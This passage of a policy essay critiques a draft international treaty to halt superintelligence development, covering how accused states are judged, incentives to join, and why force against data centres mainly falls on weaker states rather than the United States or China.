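The draft's weakest point is who judges an accused state, and some changes would be fairly easy. The council could review the evidence before anyone used force, except in a real emergency, and the accused state could respond in front of scientists from countries outside the coalition. Members could first offer a seat on the council and a share of the permitted computing power to a state that refused to join. Scher and colleagues already suggest security and access to AI infrastructure as rewards for joining.

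The balance of power would be harder to change. The countries closest to building a superintelligence are the United States and China, and nobody can safely force either of them to stop. Force is a realistic option mainly against weaker states, most of which are much further from building one. If the two leading countries bound themselves first and let others inspect them, they could credibly claim self-defence when acting against a smaller state. If they attacked its data centres while their own companies kept working towards superintelligence, the smaller state would have a stronger version of India's complaint about the nuclear treaty, because its attackers would pose the greater danger.
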